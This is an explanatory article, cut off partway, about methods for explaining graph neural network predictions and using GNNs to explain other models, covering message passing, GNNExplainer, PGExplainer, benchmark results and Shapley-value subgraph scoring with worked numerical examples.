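# Explaining graph neural networks and using graph neural networks to explain other models

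## What it means to explain a graph neural network, and to explain with one

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) and the links between pairs of them (edges). The nodes and edges can be the atoms and chemical bonds in a molecule, or the people and friendships in a social network. *Everything is Connected*, a 2023 survey by Petar Veličković, describes GNNs that estimate travel times in Google Maps, choose recommendations on Pinterest and have helped chemists find new antibiotics.

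A trained GNN, like most neural networks, doesn't explain its predictions. Since 2019 researchers have published many methods for explaining them, usually by identifying the few nodes and edges on which a prediction depends. A smaller body of work uses GNNs to explain other models, such as image classifiers and language models. The two lines of research began separately but share much of their vocabulary, so a paper with both "graph neural networks" and "explainable AI" in its title can belong to either. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and Scholtes, 2026) combined the two by applying tools from both to the internals of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

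### Message passing

Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features. For an atom these might record the element and the charge. Edges can carry features as well, such as the type of bond. The GNN then revises the nodes' numbers in rounds, one round per layer. In each round every node collects information from its neighbours and updates its own representation, a step known as message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were versions of the same pair of formulas:

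$$h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v), \qquad \text{where } m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{uv})$$

Here $h_v$ and $h_v^{\text{new}}$ are the representations of node $v$ before and after the round, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ holds the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M$ computes one message per neighbour, and $U$ combines the sum of these messages with $h_v$. Training sets the weights inside $M$ and $U$, which may differ from round to round. Since a sum is the same in any order, the numbering of the atoms doesn't affect the result.

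A simple and common special case appears in Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning*:

$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(W h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \tfrac{1}{c_{uv}} W h_u\Big)$$

$W$ is a matrix of trainable weights, $c_{uv}$ is a scaling constant and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. For example, hydrogen cyanide is a chain of three atoms, H–C–N. Suppose each atom has a single feature, its atomic number (1, 6 and 7 respectively). Let $W$ be 0.5 and every $c_{uv}$ be 1, and let $\sigma$ replace negative numbers with zero, which has no effect here because every number is positive. The example ignores edge features, so the triple bond between carbon and nitrogen is treated like any other bond. An atom's new value is then half its old value plus half the sum of its neighbours' values. For carbon, that is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (1 + 7) = 7.

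| Atom | Start | Sum of neighbours | After round 1 | Sum of neighbours | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 7 | 5.25 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |
| N | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.75 |

After one round, hydrogen's value depends only on hydrogen and carbon. After two rounds, it also depends on nitrogen, even though hydrogen and nitrogen aren't bonded, because information about nitrogen reaches carbon in the first round and hydrogen in the second. In a GNN with $k$ layers, a node's value can depend on nodes up to $k$ steps away.

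The same arithmetic shows what an explanation might look like. Suppose hydrogen's final value, 5.25, is the prediction. If we delete the C–N bond and run the two rounds again, hydrogen ends at 3.5. If we delete the H–C bond instead, it ends at 0.25, so the H–C bond matters more to this prediction. We can also weaken a bond without deleting it. If we multiply every message along C–N by 0.5, hydrogen ends at 4.375. A set of such multipliers between 0 and 1, one per edge, is called an edge mask. Many methods for explaining GNNs search for a mask that discards as much of the graph as possible without changing the prediction.

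Testing every possible deletion is easy with two edges, but 100 edges have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Scoring the edges one at a time is faster but unreliable. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) point out in *GNNExplainer* that in some tasks an edge matters only if another path in the graph forms a ring with it, so their joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate ones. Methods borrowed from image recognition also fit badly, because a pixel can be slightly darkened but a bond is either present or absent. A mask value of 0.5 gives the GNN a half-bond, which never occurred in its training data.

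### Predictions about graphs, nodes and edges

After its rounds of message passing, a GNN holds one representation per node. A graph-level prediction concerns the whole molecule, such as whether it causes mutations, and needs a further function, the readout, to combine the node representations into one answer. If the readout is a plain sum, the result for the hydrogen cyanide above is 20.5. Gilmer and colleagues made graph-level predictions of 13 quantum properties for a collection of about 130,000 small organic molecules. For 11 of the 13, their predictions matched a standard simulation to within the error that chemists accept, and their networks ran about 300,000 times faster than the simulation.

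A node-level prediction concerns a property of one atom, such as its electric charge. An edge-level prediction concerns a pair of atoms, for example whether the bond between them will break in a reaction. Both are more common on larger graphs. Veličković's examples are predicting the function of each protein in a network of interacting proteins, and predicting whether a link exists between a known drug and a disease it might treat.

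The part of the graph an explanation must cover depends on the level of the prediction. *XAI for Graphs* (Ying, 2023), a Stanford lecture by GNNExplainer's first author Rex Ying, gives the relevant part as the node's neighbourhood for a node-level prediction, the neighbourhoods of both endpoints for an edge, and the entire graph for a graph-level prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research on explanations deals with classifying nodes or graphs, while systems in use often predict links or continuous quantities.

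### Two roles and four combinations

The target model is the trained model whose behaviour someone wants explained, and the explainer is the method or model that produces the explanation. A GNN can fill either role, both or neither.

GNNExplainer explains a GNN without using another GNN, by finding an edge mask through numerical search. Gem, which Lin, Lan and Li introduced in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), explains a GNN by training a second network that also has GNN layers. Once trained, it produced explanations up to 110 times faster than the alternatives at the time. *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a GNN to explain an image classifier. Most explanation research on images and text, including heat maps over the pixels of a photograph, involves no GNN at all.

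| | The explainer is not a GNN | The explainer is a GNN |
|---|---|---|
| **The target model is a GNN** | GNNExplainer (Ying and colleagues) | Gem (Lin and colleagues) |
| **The target model is something else** | Heat maps for image classifiers | *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* |

A paper's place in this table depends on which model is being explained and which model produces the explanation. That place can change when a method is put to a new use. PGExplainer (2020) uses a small ordinary neural network to score the edges of a GNN's input, so it belongs in the top left. Tan and colleagues adapted it to transformers, so the model being explained is no longer a GNN.

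Most methods in this literature are post hoc: they examine a target model after it has been trained. In *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) contrast these with self-interpretable models, in which one module selects a subgraph, a second predicts from that subgraph alone, and the two train together. The first module produces the explanation and the second is the one being explained, though neither makes much sense without the other. This design usually sacrifices some accuracy.

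The label "GNN" is more useful if it covers only networks that receive a graph, with its edges, as input. This excludes the transformers used in language models, although they can be described as GNNs. Veličković shows that if every word in a sentence is a node, and an edge joins every pair of words, then one common kind of message passing is essentially the calculation a transformer performs. The mathematics is sound, but counting transformers as GNNs would not help sort papers, because nearly all research on language models would move into the top row.

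### Names that mislead

GNNExplainer is an optimisation method, not a GNN. In Ying and colleagues' formulation, it fits a new set of mask values for each prediction while the target's weights stay fixed, so the only GNN that runs is the one under study. Yet Packt's textbook chapter *Explaining GNNs with GNNExplainer* introduces it as "a GNN architecture designed to explain predictions from another GNN model". The mistake is easy to make because Ying's own slides have the heading "GNNExplainer Model", and software lists the method alongside PGExplainer, which does contain a neural network. The PyTorch Geometric tutorial *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* shows that PGExplainer, unlike GNNExplainer, needs a training loop before it can explain anything.

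The name "GraphXAI" is even more confusing. The survey *GraphXAI* (2025) classifies methods for explaining models of graph data, including GNNs, although its subtitle, "a survey of graph neural networks (GNNs) for explainable AI (XAI)", suggests that it covers GNNs as explainers. GraphXAI is also the name of an earlier software library for testing explanations of GNNs, which Agarwal, Queen and colleagues presented in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (2022). The similarly named *GraphXAIN* (2024) is a method that turns such explanations into written narratives, on the ground that a subgraph and a column of importance scores leave users to work out the story themselves. Like the survey and the library, it treats the GNN as the model to be explained.

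Two different surveys share the main title *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) subtitled theirs "A Taxonomic Survey", and the other, from 2022, is subtitled "An Experimental Survey".

### Explaining the model or explaining the phenomenon

Ying's lecture distinguishes explaining a phenomenon in the world from explaining a model, two goals that look alike in code. In its first example, a chemist uses a trained GNN to study what makes molecules toxic. In its second, a rejected loan applicant wants to know why the bank's model advised against the loan, a question that would be the same even if the model were wrong.

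PyTorch Geometric (PyG), an open-source library for building GNNs, makes users choose between explaining the "model" and explaining the "phenomenon". For this distinction, PyG's *torch_geometric.explain* documentation cites *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework by Kenza Amara and colleagues for evaluating explanations of GNNs. When an explainer searches for a mask, the setting changes only what it compares the GNN's output on the masked graph with. Under "model" it uses the GNN's original prediction, and under "phenomenon" it uses the true answer from the dataset. Ying and colleagues had allowed for the same choice in a footnote in 2019.

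For a classifier, PyG uses the predicted class as the reference in the "model" setting. Whenever the GNN is right, the two settings therefore have the same reference, and the explainer solves the same problem. The settings differ when the GNN is wrong. If it classifies a mutagenic molecule as harmless, the explainer looks for the atoms behind the "harmless" prediction in the "model" setting, and for the atoms that would best support a "mutagenic" prediction in the "phenomenon" setting. Both searches run through the trained GNN, so a "phenomenon" explanation is evidence about chemistry only to the extent that the GNN has learned some chemistry. If the GNN is weak, a chemist will learn mostly about the GNN from the explanation.

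### Faithfulness and plausibility

The 2022 experimental survey names two criteria for judging explanations, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the target model computes. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

MUTAG, a widely used collection of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations, shows how explaining a GNN can differ from explaining the phenomenon it predicts. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the accepted explanation for a mutagenic molecule in MUTAG is a carbon ring with an NH₂ or NO₂ group attached. Suppose that a GNN relies instead on some other fragment that happens to be common among the mutagenic molecules in its training set. An explanation that highlights the NO₂ group will then satisfy a chemist but misdescribe the GNN. The GNN's developers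 need to see the explanation that highlights the other fragment, even though it will look like a mistake.

This matters for scoring explainers, because researchers often compare an explanation with a correct answer known in advance. Agarwal and colleagues list ways this comparison can go wrong. Several patterns in the data may each be enough to give the right label, and the GNN may use only one of them. The GNN may predict poorly and base its predictions on something other than the known answer. Or the known answer may be so easy to find that a random choice of edges matches it. They propose a generator of artificial graphs that avoids these problems. Nerini and colleagues would stop using known answers altogether, because a model in use may have learned patterns that no human label describes, and an explanation should be faithful to the model's behaviour, "not the oracle".

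The second position is safer for a bank or a hospital, which has no known answers to compare with anyway. The first is still useful when researchers have planted a pattern in the data and have good reason to think that the GNN relies on it. Agreement with the pattern is then about as direct a test of faithfulness as possible. Without that reason, the score only measures how well the explainer recovers the pattern the researchers planted. In the result that launched the field, Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer beat its rivals by up to 43.0% in explanation accuracy on graphs with planted patterns. This figure is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that their GNNs had learned those patterns.

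### One prediction or the whole model

The explanations discussed so far are of single predictions. Yuan and colleagues call these instance-level and contrast them with model-level explanations, which describe a GNN's general behaviour without reference to any particular input. In 2020 they found only one model-level method, XGNN, which generates graphs that the target GNN scores highly for a chosen class.

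An instance-level explanation identifies parts of a real graph, so an expert can check it, but the expert has to check a great many of these explanations before trusting the model as a whole. A model-level explanation takes less checking, but its pattern may not match any real graph. As a middle option, GNNExplainer can explain several members of a class and merge the results into one typical pattern.

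The usual terms for the two levels, "local" and "global", are unreliable. Nerini and colleagues describe PGExplainer as producing global explanations, while Yuan and colleagues classify it as an instance-level method. Both descriptions are partly right. PGExplainer trains a single network across many graphs, but that network returns a separate edge mask for each graph, and each explanation concerns one prediction. It is an amortized explainer, meaning that it is trained once and then applied to new cases without further optimisation.

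## Masking the input graph to explain one prediction, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 the usual way to explain one prediction of a neural network was a heat map, which colours each pixel of an image or word of a text by its importance to the output. Most heat maps rely on gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input number changes. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, so a heat map takes little more computation than the prediction. But a heat map of a graph can leave out the connections between nodes, called edges. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the two best-known explainers of the period, were designed to score edges.

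### Why heat maps miss the edges

Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, tried three heat-map techniques on GNNs. One test was a toy epidemic in which the nodes were people, some sick or immune, and the edges were relationships, some only virtual. A sick person infected every neighbour connected to them by a non-virtual edge, unless that neighbour was immune.

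In one case, person 1 infected person 2. The simplest technique, which squares the gradients, assigned high importance to person 2, because someone who starts out sicker also ends up sicker. Guided backpropagation identified person 1 as important but assigned very little importance to the edge between the two people. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which splits the output into shares and passes them back through the network, assigned importance to both person 1 and the edge.

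Even that success depended on the edge having a feature, real or virtual, that could be given credit. In many graphs the edges have no features, so they get no credit, even though the presence of an edge is itself information. Images don't have this problem because pixels always sit in the same regular grid, so a heat map loses nothing by ignoring the connections between them.

One way around this is to treat the edges as input numbers. A graph's adjacency matrix is a table with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair, and software can compute a gradient for each 1. Ying and colleagues objected that these entries are discrete. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change from 1, but deleting an edge changes the entry to 0, and the slope may be very different in between. They also rejected attention weights, which some GNNs learn for their edges during training.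 An edge has the same attention weight in every prediction, yet it may matter to one node's label and not to another's.

In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan and colleagues give another reason why structure matters: in some graphs the nodes have no labels, so a score for a single node means little. The explanation has to be "a subgraph rather than a saliency map" (a gradient heat map), as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) puts it.

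### How GNNExplainer finds a mask

GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph on which the GNN still makes the same prediction. To explain a prediction about one node, it searches only the nodes whose messages can reach that node, because the rest of the graph cannot affect the prediction. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this left fewer than 100 nodes to search.

They define the goal with mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. The best explanation is the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that tells us most about the prediction $Y$:

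$$\max_{G_S} \; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the GNN's weights are fixed. The task is therefore to find the subgraph, within a size limit, that makes the GNN's prediction least uncertain.

There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer searches for an edge mask and treats each mask value as the probability of keeping that edge. In principle, the GNN should then run on many random subgraphs drawn with these probabilities. GNNExplainer instead runs it on one graph, with the probabilities as edge weights. This shortcut is mathematically justified only if the objective is convex (bowl-shaped), which it isn't for neural networks. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the shortcut by pointing to its results.

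In its common form, the search minimises a loss with three parts:

$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid m) \; + \; \alpha \sum_{e} m_e \; + \; \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{e} H(m_e)$$

Here $m_e$ is the mask value of edge $e$, $|E|$ is the number of edges, and $\hat{y}$ is the GNN's original prediction. The first term is small when the GNN still gives $\hat{y}$ a high probability on the masked graph. The $\alpha$ term penalises large explanations. In the $\beta$ term, $H(m) = -m \log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$ is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes every edge towards being fully in or fully out. This reduces the half-bond problem, in which an intermediate mask value can add meaning or noise absent from the original graph. Yuan and colleagues call this "introduced evidence". *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) still uses the same three-part loss, applying it to GNNs that classify the sprays of particles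 from high-energy collisions.

Ordinary gradient descent minimises the loss. Each round runs the GNN forwards and backwards to compute the gradient of the loss for every mask value, then moves each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each prediction needs its own mask, which Ying and colleagues trained for 100 to 300 rounds.

GNNExplainer can learn a mask over node features at the same time, with one value per feature, shared by all the nodes in the explanation. Multiplying a feature by its mask value fails when the feature is informative but happens to be zero, because removing it changes nothing. Ying and colleagues therefore replace a masked-out feature with a value drawn at random from the data. If the GNN's prediction stays the same, the feature was unimportant.

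The last step turns the mask into a subgraph. The program deletes edges whose mask values fall below a threshold, which it sets as high as it can while keeping an explanation of a chosen minimum size. For a node-level prediction, it then keeps only the connected piece that contains the node. The minimum size was 10 for real data and the size of the known answer for artificial graphs, but an analyst with no known answer has to guess the size.

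### A worked example with five edges

Take five nodes with the edges A–B, B–D, A–C, C–E and B–C. The GNN has to classify node A. Only two nodes have non-zero features: D has 4, which is evidence for the class, and E has −1, which is evidence against it. Suppose that the GNN runs two rounds of message passing, with every weight equal to 1 and no non-linear function. After two rounds, A's score on the masked graph is

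$$4 \, m_{AB} \, m_{BD} \; - \; m_{AC} \, m_{CE}$$

With all edges in place the score is 3. The standard conversion from a score $s$ to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, gives 0.95.

The search starts with every mask value at 0.5, where the score is 0.75 and the probability is 0.68. The table shows the slope of the loss at that point, with $\alpha = 0.005$. A negative slope means raising the mask value lowers the loss. The entropy term contributes nothing yet, because its slope at 0.5 is zero. The final values are invented but typical of where a long search would stop.

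| Edge | Mask at start | Slope of the loss | Mask at end | Kept, if the size is two edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.5 | −0.637 | 0.96 | yes |
| B–D | 0.5 | −0.637 | 0.96 | yes |
| A–C | 0.5 | +0.165 | 0.04 | no |
| C–E | 0.5 | +0.165 | 0.04 | no |
| B–C | 0.5 | +0.005 | 0.11 | no |

The explanation is the path A–B–D. On this path alone the score is 4 and the probability is 0.98, which is higher than on the whole graph. The search has removed both the evidence against the class and the irrelevant edge B–C, and someone who sees only the result can't tell the two apart. If we ask for three edges instead of two, the explanation also includes B–C, which has no effect on the prediction.

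### Planted houses, cycles and grids

Ying and colleagues made their test graphs by attaching small shapes to larger graphs and trained a GNN to recognise the nodes in the shapes. The shape around a node is then the correct explanation for the GNN's prediction about that node.

The BA-Shapes graph consists of a random network of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached at random places and some random edges added as noise. The GNN had to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of none. BA-Community joins two such graphs and adds node features, which makes eight classes. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid uses three-by-three grids instead.

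An explainer does well if it scores the edges inside the shape above the edges outside it. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the shape scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The baselines were the gradients of the adjacency matrix and the attention weights of a GNN that has them. Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, list the scores, together with those of their own method, PGExplainer, and two datasets of whole graphs:

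| Dataset | Gradients | Attention | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.815 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.945 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.667 | 0.612 | 0.875 | 0.907 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.717 | 0.674 | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| MUTAG | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.873 |

GNNExplainer beat both baselines, attention and gradients, on all four of Ying and colleagues' artificial graphs. Their headline gain of 43.0% matches the relative improvement over attention, the weaker baseline, on Tree-Grid (0.875 versus 0.612). The gain over gradients was 31% on Tree-Grid and only about 5% on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles.

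For real data, Ying and colleagues showed examples but no scores. In MUTAG's molecules, GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the NH₂ and NO₂ groups. In Reddit threads, where an edge means one user replied to another, it highlighted tree-like patterns in general discussions and two or three users answering many others in question-and-answer threads. These explanations are plausible, but the examples don't establish that they are faithful to the model.

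Luo and colleagues later scored MUTAG, and GNNExplainer came last of the four methods. Part of the reason is a disagreement about the right answer. Ying and colleagues had counted the carbon ring as a success. Luo and colleagues point out that the ring appears in harmless molecules as well, so they counted only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups. An explainer that highlights the ring gains by the earlier standard and loses by the later one. (Whether planted shapes are a sound test at all became a dispute of its own from 2021.)

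### PGExplainer trains one network for all predictions

GNNExplainer describes a whole class by explaining its members one by one, aligning their subgraphs with that of a typical member, and taking a median. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, argued that working case by case was too slow for large datasets and missed what the predictions have in common. Their method, PGExplainer, learns a rule for scoring edges and applies it to every case.

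The rule is a small multilayer perceptron, a neural network without message passing. For each edge, it takes the GNN's final representations of the two endpoints and returns one number, $\omega$. Those representations already summarise each endpoint's surroundings, so the perceptron can identify an edge as part of a ring without taking the rest of the ring as input. For node-level predictions, it also takes the representation of the node being explained, because an edge may matter to one node's prediction but not to another's. In the experiments, the perceptron had 40 or 60 inputs and 64 hidden units.

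A higher $\omega$ means a higher probability of keeping the edge. To train the perceptron, PGExplainer has to sample masks with these probabilities, but a coin toss has no slope, so gradient descent can't pass through it. Luo and colleagues replaced the coin toss with a smooth formula:

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. If $\omega = 2$, which corresponds to an 88% chance of keeping the edge, and $\epsilon = 0.3$, then at a temperature of 0.1 the mask value is practically 1, and the formula behaves like a coin toss that either keeps or drops the edge. At a temperature of 2 the value is 0.64, and at 5 it is 0.56. Low temperatures give mask values closer to 0 or 1 but make the perceptron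 harder to train. Luo and colleagues lowered the temperature from 5 to 2 during training, so the GNN still received many partial edges.

Each training step samples masks for many predictions, runs the frozen GNN on the masked graphs and compares the results with the original predictions. Backpropagating the errors through the GNN updates the perceptron, with size and entropy penalties much like GNNExplainer's added to the loss. PGExplainer is amortized, meaning that after training it explains a new graph with one run of the GNN and one pass of the perceptron over the edges. Unlike GNNExplainer, it explains only edges, not node features.

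PGExplainer had the best score on all six datasets in the table. The largest gain that Luo and colleagues report is 24.7% over GNNExplainer on BA-2motifs, where the GNN must decide whether a graph contains a house or a five-node ring. On the same data, the gain is about 20% over a simpler baseline, which averages the gradients of an edge's two endpoints and scored 0.773.

PGExplainer was also 12 to 108 times faster per explanation than GNNExplainer. On Tree-Cycles, for example, it took 6 milliseconds, compared with 690 for GNNExplainer. These figures exclude training, which took between about 5 and 43 seconds. With training included, PGExplainer's total time falls below GNNExplainer's after about eight explanations on BA-Shapes and after more than 100 on MUTAG, so it saves much time only when there are many predictions to explain.

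### Different GNNs and different runs

The scores in the table come from a GNN that Ying and colleagues had designed for these experiments. For the journal version, Luo and colleagues repeated the tests on a graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used type of GNN. PGExplainer still had the best score on five of the six datasets, the exception being Tree-Grid, where it scored 0.683 and GNNExplainer scored 0.714. But most scores fell sharply. On BA-2motifs, GNNExplainer scored 0.498, no better than guessing, and PGExplainer scored 0.566.

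The GCN's lower accuracy, which Luo and colleagues give as the reason for the drop, can't fully explain it. On BA-Shapes the GCN classified every test node correctly, and GNNExplainer's score still fell from 0.925 to 0.742. On BA-2motifs the GCN was right 95% of the time. Either the explainers failed on this type of network or the GCN reached the right answers using something other than the planted shape, and AUROC alone can't show which.

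In the journal version, replacing the perceptron with a GCN did not improve the explanations, presumably because the node representations already contain the structural information. Training the explainer and the GNN together gave explanations about as good as PGExplainer's or better, and on Tree-Cycles it raised the GNN's accuracy from 94% to 98%. In a study of brain scans from 460 people, the importance scores PGExplainer gave to 76 brain regions agreed loosely with a conventional statistical analysis (a rank correlation of 0.33).

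In their 2020 meta-review of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, the NeurIPS referees praised the results but asked Luo and colleagues to make sure that others could reproduce them, and to stop calling the explanations "global". In 2025, *LogicXGNN* reported that the quality of PGExplainer's explanations depends heavily on its settings and on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

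GNNExplainer's explanations also vary from run to run because it starts from random mask values. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measured how much the six top-ranked edges differed between runs on Tree-Grid. The average distance was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer, where 0 means identical explanations. These distances fell to 2.21 and 0.13 with an added training term that keeps the GNN's internal representation of the explanation close to that of the original graph.

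### What a mask adds to a gradient

GNNExplainer optimizes its mask over hundreds of gradient steps. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* that on simple GNNs the mask differs little from the gradients themselves.

Their main result concerns a GNN that chooses between two classes. If increasing an edge's weight from 0 to 1 always raises the score of the predicted class, the best mask value for that edge is 1, and if it always lowers the score, the best value is 0. This is because the probability of the predicted class rises with its score, so the optimum lies at one end of the range. The best value therefore depends only on the sign of the gradient. For a GNN with a single layer and no non-linear function, the best explanation consists of exactly the edges with positive gradients.

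In the five-edge example, the gradients of A's score on the full graph are 4 for A–B and B–D, −1 for A–C and C–E, and 0 for B–C. One backward pass through the GNN computes all five. GNNExplainer needs hundreds of passes to produce a mask close to 1 for A–B and B–D and close to 0 for the other three edges, so the mask does not distinguish the opposing edges from the irrelevant one.

The penalties do little to change this. The size penalty pushes every edge's mask value down by the same small amount. The entropy penalty has no effect on average at the start, and afterwards it makes each mask value move faster in the direction of its first step.

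He and colleagues tested the prediction with a rule they call Positive Gradients, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They compared masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional. In one test, a single-layer GNN predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, and GNNExplainer's masks had a similarity of 0.998 to those from Positive Gradients. When they used GNNExplainer to explain the opposite class, it kept the opposing edges instead. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave a similarity of 0.974 to the original gradients, but this requires running an already computationally heavy search twice.

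The similarity fell to 0.847 with a four-layer GNN that predicted a node's distance from the nearest infected node. He and colleagues also checked how often real GNNs meet the condition in the proof. As the edge weight went from 1 to 0, few gradients changed sign in node classification, but nearly all did in graph classification. The proof therefore does not apply to graph classification, although GNNExplainer's masks still resembled Positive Gradients there.

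In a GNN without non-linear functions, the gradient of the score with respect to an edge in one layer equals the change in the score when that edge is deleted from that layer. This may not hold when the edge is deleted from the input graph, because several layers use the same edge. If node A in the example had a feature of 1, that value could travel to B and back, adding $m_{AB}^2$ to the score. The slope of this term at $m_{AB} = 1$ is 2, but deleting the edge reduces the term by only 1. The objection that gradients are a poor guide to the effect of deletion is therefore sound in general, but weaker than it looked in 2019.

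These results make it hard to justify using GNNExplainer by default, because it is slow. *Parallelizing Node-Level Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that GNNExplainer took 2,340 seconds on CiteSeer, a small citation network by current standards. Splitting the network into 16 parts cut the time to 211 seconds or less but changed some of the explanations.

In the 2026 benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, GNNExplainer took 0.9 to 2.7 seconds per explanation, while multiplying each input by its gradient took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds. The benchmark deletes edges in the order the explainer ranks them and counts how often the GNN's output falls faster than under random deletion. A random ranking is expected to score 0.5, although ties can push a score lower. GNNExplainer scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on edges, and the gradient method scored between 0.83 and 1.00. GNNExplainer did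 much better on node features in classification, at 0.90 against 0.94 for nodes.

GNNExplainer's search follows gradients through the GNN. According to He and colleagues, its results are weak because it then discards the sizes of those gradients, which are needed to rank edges. This explanation fits the method better than the one from Nerini and colleagues, who blame noise from random perturbations.

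PGExplainer runs faster than GNNExplainer once trained, but gradients are faster still. *GNNShap* (2024) timed all three on two large graphs, Reddit and ogbn-products. Gradients took 0.56 and 0.36 seconds, GNNExplainer took about 100 seconds on each, and PGExplainer took 1.89 and 0.65 seconds, plus what appear to be 492 and 171 seconds of training. Deleting the ten edges that gradients ranked highest changed the GNN's output more than deleting the top ten from either of the other methods. When the test instead kept the top-ranked edges and deleted others, both mask methods did better than gradients on Reddit and worse on ogbn-products.

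The proofs by He and colleagues do not extend to PGExplainer. Its perceptron has to apply the same rule to every edge, so it can't simply copy the sign of each gradient, and a shared rule might filter out noise that affects single predictions. He and colleagues leave explainers of this kind to future work.

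## Subgraphs, paths and minimal changes as explanations, 2020 to 2026

Edge masks and gradients score each edge separately, so they poorly describe edges that matter only together. In a nitro group (NO₂), for example, a nitrogen atom is bonded to two oxygen atoms. Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of causing mutations when both bonds are present, 0.2 when one is missing and 0.1 when both are missing. If we score each bond by how much deleting it lowers the probability, each gets 0.7. These scores add up to 1.4, but deleting both bonds lowers the probability by only 0.8. If we instead start with neither bond and score each by how much adding it raises the probability, each gets 0.1, and the scores add up to only 0.2.

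Redundancy causes a different problem. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, deleting any single bond does not change it, so every bond gets a score of zero.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, used the nitro group to argue that earlier explainers overlook the joint effects of edges. This criticism is a little unfair to GNNExplainer, which adjusts all its mask values together, but it still outputs only one number per edge. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, concluded that scores for separate features can't capture the non-linear effects of edges, and that the subgraph explanations available at the time weren't faithful either.

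### Scoring whole subgraphs

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, introduced SubgraphX, which scores connected subgraphs as wholes. The score is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that the player adds on joining the team, taken over every order in which the players could arrive:

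$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of all players, $S$ is any team without player $i$, and $f(S)$ is what that team wins. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In SubgraphX, $f(S)$ is the GNN's output, the candidate subgraph counts as one player, and each node outside it is a separate player.

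Suppose a molecule has two players, a nitro group and a carbon ring, and the GNN outputs 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with the nitro group alone, 0.2 with the ring alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order of arrival | Nitro group adds | Ring adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro group, then ring | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Ring, then nitro group | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

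The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the full molecule and the empty one. Deletion scores would be 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to more than that difference. But Shapley values alone don't show that two parts work together. The two bonds of the nitro group in the opening example would get 0.4 each, the same as two unrelated bonds that each add 0.4. SubgraphX avoids this by treating the pair as a single player, which gets the full 0.8.

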